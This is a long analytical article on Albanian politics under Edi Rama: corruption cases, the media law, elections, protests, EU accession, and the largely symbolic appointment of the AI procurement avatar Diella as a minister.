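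In June 2019 the German newspaper Bild published wiretaps from an Albanian investigation into a criminal group in Durrës. In them, Socialist politicians, including the city's mayor, Vangjush Dako, discussed votes for the 2017 election with members of the group. Other recordings concerned a 2016 by-election in Dibra. Rama said that the conversations contained nothing illegal, accused those behind the leak of a political campaign and announced that he would sue the paper. His first point was weak, because a party has no lawful reason to discuss voters with gangsters. The recordings do not show how many votes changed, and the Socialists' lead in 2017 was large.

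A 2015 law, which the Socialists had voted for, barred people with serious criminal convictions from office. Lenja reports that it had removed dozens of deputies, mayors and officials by 2019. Some kept their influence. Aqif Rakipi, a deputy, lost his seat in 2018, but in 2021 his son Orlando, until then almost unknown, entered parliament for the Socialists with some 16,000 personal votes.

The incinerator affair involved more money. Between 2014 and 2017 the government awarded contracts for three waste-burning plants, in Elbasan, Fier and Tirana, to a small circle of connected companies. The companies had proposed the projects themselves and faced little real competition. The state paid large sums, but the Tirana plant, the biggest, was not built. SPAK alleged that the owners had siphoned off money through false invoices and bribed officials. A court convicted the former environment minister,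 Lefter Koka, in 2023. Ahmetaj fled the same year and claimed from abroad that Rama and Veliaj had been behind the scheme. Rama denied it, defended the plants as an answer to a real waste problem, and said that anyone who had stolen must answer for it personally.

Rama has responded to most of the cases against his allies by saying that guilt is individual. That is legally correct, and no court has convicted him of anything, but it is less satisfying politically because he chose these ministers and his cabinet approved the contracts. Bertelsmann Stiftung found that in almost all high-level investigations, politicians had put associates in key posts, and the associates had steered contracts to relatives and friendly firms. In one 2024 case, the sister of two men arrested as members of a criminal network in Elbasan ran the agency that oversees building permits. She had no obvious experience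 in the field, and the agency reported directly to the Prime Minister's Office.

### The media law

Rama had complained for years about slander in the media, and in 2018 his government announced what it called an anti-defamation package. Parliament passed it on 18 December 2019. The package extended the powers of the Audiovisual Media Authority, which licenses broadcasters, to news sites. Anyone who felt harmed by an article could demand its removal, and the site had 72 hours to respond. A complaints committee then had another 72 hours to decide. Fines could reach 800,000 leks, about €6,500, and the site had to pay before a court heard its appeal.

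Meta, by now President and an enemy of Rama, vetoed the package in January 2020. The *Opinion on draft amendments to Law N°97/2013 on the Audiovisual Media Service* (2020) by the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, recommended that parliament reconsider. The text was so vague that it could cover private bloggers, and the fines could ruin small outlets. The commission also doubted the independence of the authority's members, whom parliament appointed, though the authority had voted three to two against the reform. The Constitutional Court and the High Court could not offer much protection because vetting had left them with too few judges to work properly.

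The government argued that anonymous sites spread lies quickly and that existing law could not stop them, citing false rumours that had caused panic after an earthquake. The Venice Commission accepted that the problem was real. Only about 45 of more than 700 news portals had known owners. The Commission encouraged the media to regulate themselves instead. Three months later, press freedom groups including SafeJournalists warned that the government meant to pass the text without the recommended changes, but the package never took effect.

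Ownership of the larger media is probably the greater problem. Bertelsmann Stiftung reports that five family business groups largely control television and print, and that most of them belong to the political patronage system. An owner who also wants building permits or state contracts has a reason to keep reporters away from the government's affairs. Rama could be heavy-handed himself. In 2022 he barred individual journalists from his press conferences for weeks or months, for what he called re-education.

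### Elections, protests and the EU

In February 2017 the Democrats, led by Lulzim Basha, pitched a tent outside Rama's office and said they would boycott the coming election. Rama ended the boycott in May by giving them several ministries until polling day. On 25 June the Socialists won 74 seats and no longer needed Meta's party to govern. Observers reported widespread allegations of vote-buying and pressure on voters.

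In February 2019 most opposition deputies gave up their seats, and months of sometimes violent protests followed. The opposition demanded Rama's resignation and a transitional government, but he refused to leave except through an election. The opposition then boycotted the local elections of 30 June, and the Socialists won almost every town hall in the country. The boycott helped Rama, but it was the opposition's own decision, which complicates the argument that he alone weakened the institutions. On 25 April 2021 his party again won 74 seats, in a parliamentary election that the opposition contested.

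Albania had applied to join the EU in 2009 and became a candidate in June 2014. EU governments agreed to open talks in March 2020, after France and others had blocked them the year before. A dispute between Bulgaria and North Macedonia, whose application the EU had tied to Albania's, delayed the first conference until July 2022. Negotiations on the first group of chapters, which covers the rule of law, began in October 2024.

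### Stability or autocratic rule?

The first argument for Rama is stability. After the collapse of 1997 and the deaths of 2011, the Socialists have governed Albania without interruption since 2013. According to the Bertelsmann Stiftung, the economy grew by about 4% in both 2023 and 2024, and public debt fell from 75% of output in 2021 to 56% in 2024. The foundation credits the long Socialist majority with providing the stability to carry out painful reforms. A 2023 survey found that 60% of Albanians trusted the new anti-corruption bodies, far more than trusted parliament.

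Lenja, a historian and journalist, made the opposite case in August 2026. He described a system of power spanning the party, elections, local government, the media and construction, in which the opposition may compete but faces formidable obstacles to winning. In his account, Rama persuades the EU that he is its best hope for stability and reform while using undemocratic means at home to make defeat unlikely. Lenja called this style autocratic, though he did not think Rama was unbeatable.

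Lenja's 2025 paper describes one of the means. The Socialists assign voters to party workers known as *patronazhistë* ("patrons"), who report on their political leanings. Many of these workers are public employees, and a list of more than 9,000 of them that leaked in 2021 included police and soldiers. The party said its volunteers had collected the information by ordinary canvassing. Lenja adds that each civil servant must secure five to ten votes. This can hardly be true across the administration, since 150,000 employees with five votes each would account for nearly the whole Socialist vote in 2025. But even if only some employees have to do this, it could frighten those whose jobs depend on the party.

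International ratings are just as divided. In March 2026 the V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research centre that rates democracies using thousands of experts, moved Albania from "electoral democracy" to "electoral autocracy". The label applies to countries that hold multiparty elections but fall short on free expression, free association or fair voting, according to Tirana Times' *Albania Slips Into Electoral Autocracy* (2026). Albania was a borderline case, and Democracy Without Borders noted that classifications are less certain near the threshold. In the same month, European Western Balkans' *Serbia classified as moderate autocracy, other WB countries as defective democracies* (2026) reported that Bertelsmann Stiftung had ranked Albania first in the region for the quality of its democracy. Some of the disagreement may be due to timing, because the foundation's review ends in January 2025,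 while V-Dem's data run to the end of that year and include another election.

Independent prosecutors have charged two of Rama's deputies, so "autocrat" is too strong a word for him. But those prosecutors exist largely because the EU and the United States insisted on them. Where foreign governments pressed less, as with party lists, the state payroll and television ownership, power gathered around Rama and he did little to disperse it. Parliament suffered most. Bertelsmann Stiftung found that it approved many government bills without debate, and blamed the feuding opposition as well as the majority.

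## The 2025 election, the fourth term and the AI minister Diella

### The election of 11 May 2025

Rama campaigned for a fourth term on the promise that Albania would join the EU by 2030. His main opponent was again Berisha, who was 80 and faced corruption charges from SPAK. The Socialists won about 53% of the vote and 83 of the 140 seats, nine more than in 2021. The Democrats and their allies won about a third of the vote and 50 seats, and four small parties shared the other seven. Turnout was a little over 40%, down from 46% in 2021, though the register includes a great many emigrants. Albanians abroad could vote by post for the first time.

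OSCE observers found that voters had a real choice and that officials ran the election professionally, but that the parties did not compete on equal terms. They criticised the Socialists for using public resources and the powers of office in the campaign, and heard of pressure on public employees. The government had also blocked the video app TikTok in March, citing child safety after a schoolboy's killing. The opposition said the block cut it off from young voters.

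Berisha rejected the result, alleging vote-buying and intimidation on a huge scale, and called a demonstration for 16 May, when European leaders were meeting in Tirana. The observers' findings support part of his complaint, but they do not show that the Democrats would have won a fair contest, since the Socialists led by about twenty points. Individual allegations of fraud have persisted, and in November 2026 SPAK questioned a Socialist deputy, Sara Mila, over suspected vote-buying in Elbasan.

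### How a chatbot became a minister

Diella (from *diell*, "sun") first appeared on e-Albania on 19 January 2025, as a text chatbot that directed people to the right service. AKSHI built it with Microsoft, using OpenAI's language models, and wrote the scripts that guide its replies. A later version added a voice and an animated figure in the traditional dress of Zadrima, a region in the north. The actress Anila Bisha provided its face and voice. By mid-2025 Diella had helped people obtain more than 36,000 documents, which e-Albania's existing software produced.

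On 11 September 2025 Rama announced that Diella would join his new cabinet. He planned to give it responsibility for public tenders step by step, and promised that they would become "100% free of corruption". For each contract, several officials normally describe what the state wants to buy, set a maximum price, and compare the offers. At each stage an official can favour a friend, for example by writing a specification that only one company can meet. Rama wanted to take these decisions away from people who could be bribed or threatened. He had reasoned the same way about the metal kiosks when he was mayor.

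The appointment had much less legal effect than the announcement suggested. The Albanian constitution allows only people eligible for election to parliament to become ministers, so President Bajram Begaj's decree made the Prime Minister responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. Rama holds whatever powers come with the post and is accountable for how the system is used.

Parliament met on 18 September to debate the cabinet and its programme. Rama presented a video in which the animated Diella gave a speech, saying "I'm not here to replace people, but to help them." Opposition deputies protested loudly and did not vote. The session ended after 25 minutes, with 82 Socialist votes in favour. Andi Bushati, a political analyst, said it was unprecedented for a government to take office without the customary debate. Both the opposition's protest and Rama's decision to put a video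 at the centre of the session contributed to that.

Gazment Bardhi, who leads the Democratic deputies, called Diella "a propaganda fantasy" and a façade for the government's daily thefts. Erjon Curraj, writing in Balkan Insight, was more sympathetic. He thought standard criteria and a digital record of each step could reduce officials' discretion. But he asked who would be accountable for a wrong decision, how a rejected bidder could get a fair hearing, and what would happen if someone broke into the system. The last question was reasonable after the cyberattack of July 2022.

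That October, Rama made the project harder to take seriously by announcing that Diella was "pregnant" with 83 children. He meant digital assistants, one for each Socialist deputy.

### What Diella had done by late 2026

There is no sign that Diella decided any tenders in its first fourteen months as a minister. The clearest evidence is a speech Rama gave in November 2026, published in the state Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. He said that Albania was now ready to start building its new electronic procurement system. Diella was still being prepared for its part in that system.

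Under the plan, each company would have a virtual file that draws on more than 40 public registers, so it would no longer have to collect certificates before bidding. Diella would also oversee the technical specifications, the calculation of maximum prices and the evaluation of bids. A specialised state body, the Central Purchasing Operator, would buy for the ministries, and Rama wanted town halls to use it too. 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* reports that he announced a second assistant, "Gjoni", to work alongside Diella.

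The Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike* reports that the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, said she aimed to bring AI into procurement by the autumn of 2027, two years after Diella's appointment. She was speaking at the signing of a six-month agreement under which UNOPS, the United Nations agency for projects and procurement, will give the purchasing body technical support.

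In his November speech, Rama also defended the existing procurement system. He said that contracts negotiated without a published call for offers had fallen from 31% of all procedures in 2012 to 2.4% in 2025, and that 23% of Albanian contracts had attracted only one bidder, compared with 32.3% in the EU. He added that small and medium-sized firms won 93% of contracts and that SIGMA, a programme that assesses public administration for the EU, had given Albanian procurement 81 points out of 100, the best score in the region.

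These figures are respectable, and the fall in direct negotiation is a real improvement if both years were counted the same way. But they cover only the formal features of tenders. The share of procedures can differ from the share of money, and a tender counts as competitive even if its two bidders have agreed on the winner. The high share of small firms mostly reflects an economy with few large ones, and Rama conceded that the EU's economy has a different structure. None of the improvement can be credited to Diella, because the new system does not exist yet.

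Rama's account of Diella's purpose has also changed. In September 2025 the attraction was that software would take over responsibilities from officials. In the November speech he promised technology at every stage of a tender, but people would still make the decisions. He had already made the case for this at the United Nations General Assembly on 25 September 2026, where, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026), he said that Albania had not created Diella to transfer sovereignty from people to machines. "No algorithm inherits constitutional responsibility," he said, and every decision that affects the public must have a legal mandate, a human institution and a name behind it. This sound principle answers Curraj's question about accountability. It also gives up most of what made the original announcement remarkable, because officials who make the final decision can still be bribed.

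In the same speech, Rama opposed restricting or banning AI. Gazeta Shqip's *Qëndrimi për IA në OKB, Rama* quotes him as saying that the answer was better intelligence in the hands of those who bear responsibility.

Diella stayed in place after the cabinet changes of October 2026. On 23 October a new Ministry of Public Administration replaced the office of the minister of state for public administration and anti-corruption, dropping "anti-corruption" from the title. A week later the columnist Gëllçi, in *Kryeministri po e kupton çfarë është Diella*, welcomed "good news" from the Prime Minister's office and suggested that Rama was beginning to understand what Diella is. But 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* still called Diella a minister in mid-November, when the government released a video of the avatar presenting the purchasing reform.

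### The cases against Veliaj, Balluku and AKSHI

While Rama was promising clean tenders, SPAK was investigating people close to him over contracts and permits. Erion Veliaj, the mayor of Tirana and for years a likely successor to Rama, was the first to be arrested, on 10 February 2025, three months before the election. SPAK accuses him of corruption, money laundering and hiding assets, and alleges that businessmen who needed permits or contracts from the city paid companies and organisations linked to his wife. Veliaj denies everything and calls the case political.

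Rama complained at first that Albanian courts were too quick to jail people before trial. In September 2025, however, his government dismissed Veliaj for being absent from work. The Constitutional Court overturned the dismissal in November, so Veliaj remained mayor while in prison. Manushi (2026), in *Imprisoned Mayor Veliaj Rejects Surgery in Fier*, reported on 23 November 2026 that he was still in pretrial detention, in the southern town of Fier, and had refused an operation at a hospital he did not trust. By then he had spent 21 months in custody without a conviction, which is a fair complaint whether or not he is guilty.

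Belinda Balluku's case was more dangerous for the government. She was deputy prime minister and had been in charge of infrastructure since 2019. SPAK charged her with violating the equality of bidders in two road tenders, for the Llogara tunnel on the southern coast road and a section of Tirana's outer ring road. On 20 November 2025 the special anti-corruption court suspended her and barred her from leaving the country. Balluku had earlier told parliament that she would not comment on open investigations and that she supported the justice reform. Rama took the suspension to the Constitutional Court, arguing that a criminal court had no power to remove a member of the government.

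In December SPAK asked parliament for permission to arrest her. Rama replaced her as deputy prime minister with Albana Koçiu on 26 February 2026, and she left the infrastructure ministry on 6 March. But the Socialist majority refused to allow her arrest. In November 2026 Rama still stood by that vote, according to Top Channel's *E PLOTË/ “Në 2027 nis përgatitja e traktatit të anëtarësimit në BE”* (2026).

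The majority had protected Saimir Tahiri in the same way in 2017. Balluku's prosecution can continue, as his did, but no court has convicted her. Still, the vote is hard to reconcile with Rama's usual argument that guilt is individual and that the courts should decide, since his deputies overruled the prosecutors on whether to detain her before the outcome. His defenders can answer that a minister who has lost her office and may not travel does not need to be detained, and Veliaj's 21 months in detention give that answer some weight.

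The third case concerns Diella's makers. In December 2025 judges put AKSHI's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy under house arrest on suspicion of rigging the agency's tenders. 24 Orë's *OCCRP* cites the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists, as writing that the investigation also concerned cooperation with a criminal group. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026), a report by the Spanish news agency EFE on Diella's first anniversary, still described the case as under investigation.

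Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, went much further and called Diella a smokescreen for a petty scheme to embezzle public money. The investigation of AKSHI does not establish that accusation, since an agency that rigs contracts may still build a chatbot for ordinary reasons. The investigation is damaging even so, because Rama chose AKSHI to write the rules that Diella follows, connect it to the registers and buy the equipment, and the agency is itself suspected of manipulating tenders.

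In a November 2026 speech, Rama responded to scandals like these by comparing government to hospitals. One operation that goes wrong becomes news, he said, while 60,000 successful ones a year do not. The comparison is less convincing because SPAK's cases involve officials as senior as the capital's mayor, the minister who ran the largest public works, and the head of the state's computer agency.

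### The protests of 2025 and 2026

The Balluku case led the Democrats to resume street protests. From December 2025 they held rallies in Tirana to demand Rama's resignation, and some supporters threw petrol bombs at his office. Similar protests had been frequent since 2017 and had never forced him out. Many Albanians who disliked Rama did not want Berisha to return to power.

In May 2026, protests began against a luxury resort backed by Jared Kushner, US President Donald Trump's son-in-law. Kushner's plans cover the island of Sazan, a former military base, and the nearby coast at Zvërnec, beside the protected Vjosa-Narta lagoon. Conservationists had argued for two years that building there would destroy bird and sea turtle nesting grounds, and that parliament had loosened the law on protected areas in 2024 to allow such projects. Rama defended the plans, saying that a poor country with a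 beautiful coast needs expensive tourism. The dispute grew into mass demonstrations.

In his United Nations speech on the power of algorithms to spread lies, Rama spoke about the protests in Tirana. He granted that citizens had had reasons to protest, but said they had suddenly found themselves protesting against a phantom: "Fear became anger, anger became mobilisation." The resort plans were real, although false stories may well have circulated too. Rama's government had given the Sazan project the privileges of a strategic investment at the end of 2024.

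In October students took up the demand for his resignation. On 21 October, during the protests, the government announced two changes in its ranks (Koha Jonë, *Dy ndryshime në qeveri këtë të mërkurë*, 2026). Both were appointments of new deputy ministers (Noka, *Emërime të reja në qeveri*, 2026). Lecturers declared a boycott of teaching at all public universities and rejected talks with Rama. Police and demonstrators clashed on Tirana's main boulevard, and the police made arrests.

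The protesters agreed that Rama should leave but on little else. At the end of October the Democrats moved their own rally from the Prime Minister's office to the education ministry, and one of their politicians accused Arlind Qori and "his communists" of serving Rama. Qori leads the Together Movement, a small left-wing party that won its first seat in 2025. In November he said he would run for mayor of Tirana but that the protest came first. A divided opposition helps Rama in any election, even when many people are demonstrating against him.

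### The challenge inside the Socialist Party

Rama addressed the party's national assembly on 14 November 2026 and, according to Top Channel, forgave Veliaj. Two days later, Veliaj urged parliament from prison to vote Rama out. Manushi (2026) wrote in *Imprisoned Mayor Veliaj calls for a vote of no confidence* that Veliaj accused Rama of weakening democracy inside the party and rewarding personal loyalty instead of debate and merit.

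Under the 2008 constitutional amendments, parliament can remove a Prime Minister only by electing a successor with at least 71 votes. Even if every deputy from the other parties backed the same candidate, which is hard to imagine, they would still need votes from 14 of the 83 Socialists elected in 2025.

Elisa Spiropali challenged Rama within the Socialist Party. She had been speaker of parliament and then foreign minister until Rama replaced her in the February 2026 reshuffle. Tirana Times' *Spiropali Challenges PM Rama's Leadership of the Socialist Party* (2026) reported on 25 November that she was calling for an open leadership contest. By then the Socialist parliamentary group had expelled her and SPAK had put her under criminal investigation. The party has not held such a contest since 2009, and under the principle its members endorsed in 2016, Rama's latest election victory entitles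 him to stay on as leader.

Both critics have obvious reasons to turn on Rama now, and both rose under the system they condemn, but they knew the leadership from inside. Whether other Socialists follow them probably depends on the local elections of 9 May 2027. Rama took personal charge of the preparations and met ministers and the party's regional leaders about them on 20 November. Albeu's *Rama mbledh ministrat dhe drejtuesit politikë të qarqeve në Kryeministri* (2026) places the meeting at 8 a.m. in the Prime Minister's office. The meeting is a small example of the overlap between party and state that the observers had criticised the year before.

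### The EU by 2030?

Rama's strongest argument for staying in office is still EU accession. Negotiations moved quickly after October 2024, and by November 2025 the two sides had opened every group of chapters. But to close each chapter, Albania must still show that it has adopted the EU's rules and applies them, and all the member states must agree. Each of them must then ratify the accession treaty.

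The government wants to finish the talks by the end of 2027. In Dublin on 11 November 2026, Rama called that date "ambitious, but possible" (Quku, 2026, *Procesi i integrimit, Edi Rama nga Dublini*). Three days later he told the party assembly that preparation of the accession treaty would begin in 2027. The remaining work includes meeting the EU's environmental standards, which Tirana Times estimated would cost €9.8 billion. That is roughly the size of the draft state budget, though Albania could spread the cost over many years and would receive EU money for part of it. The treatment of SPAK may matter as much as the cost, because progress on the rule-of-law chapters determines how fast all the others can move, and the vote to protect Balluku gives hesitant governments a reason to wait.

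At the end of November Rama showed no sign of preparing to leave office. In 24 Orë's *“2027-a, viti i Shqipërisë”, Rama* he called 2027 "the year of Albania" and said that the country was not looking for shortcuts. On 21 November he had opened the campaign for Tirana's city hall with a programme called "Tirana 2030". Albeu's *Rama* (2026) reports that he told the city's Socialists that they would win the capital again and that the road to union with Europe ran through their party.
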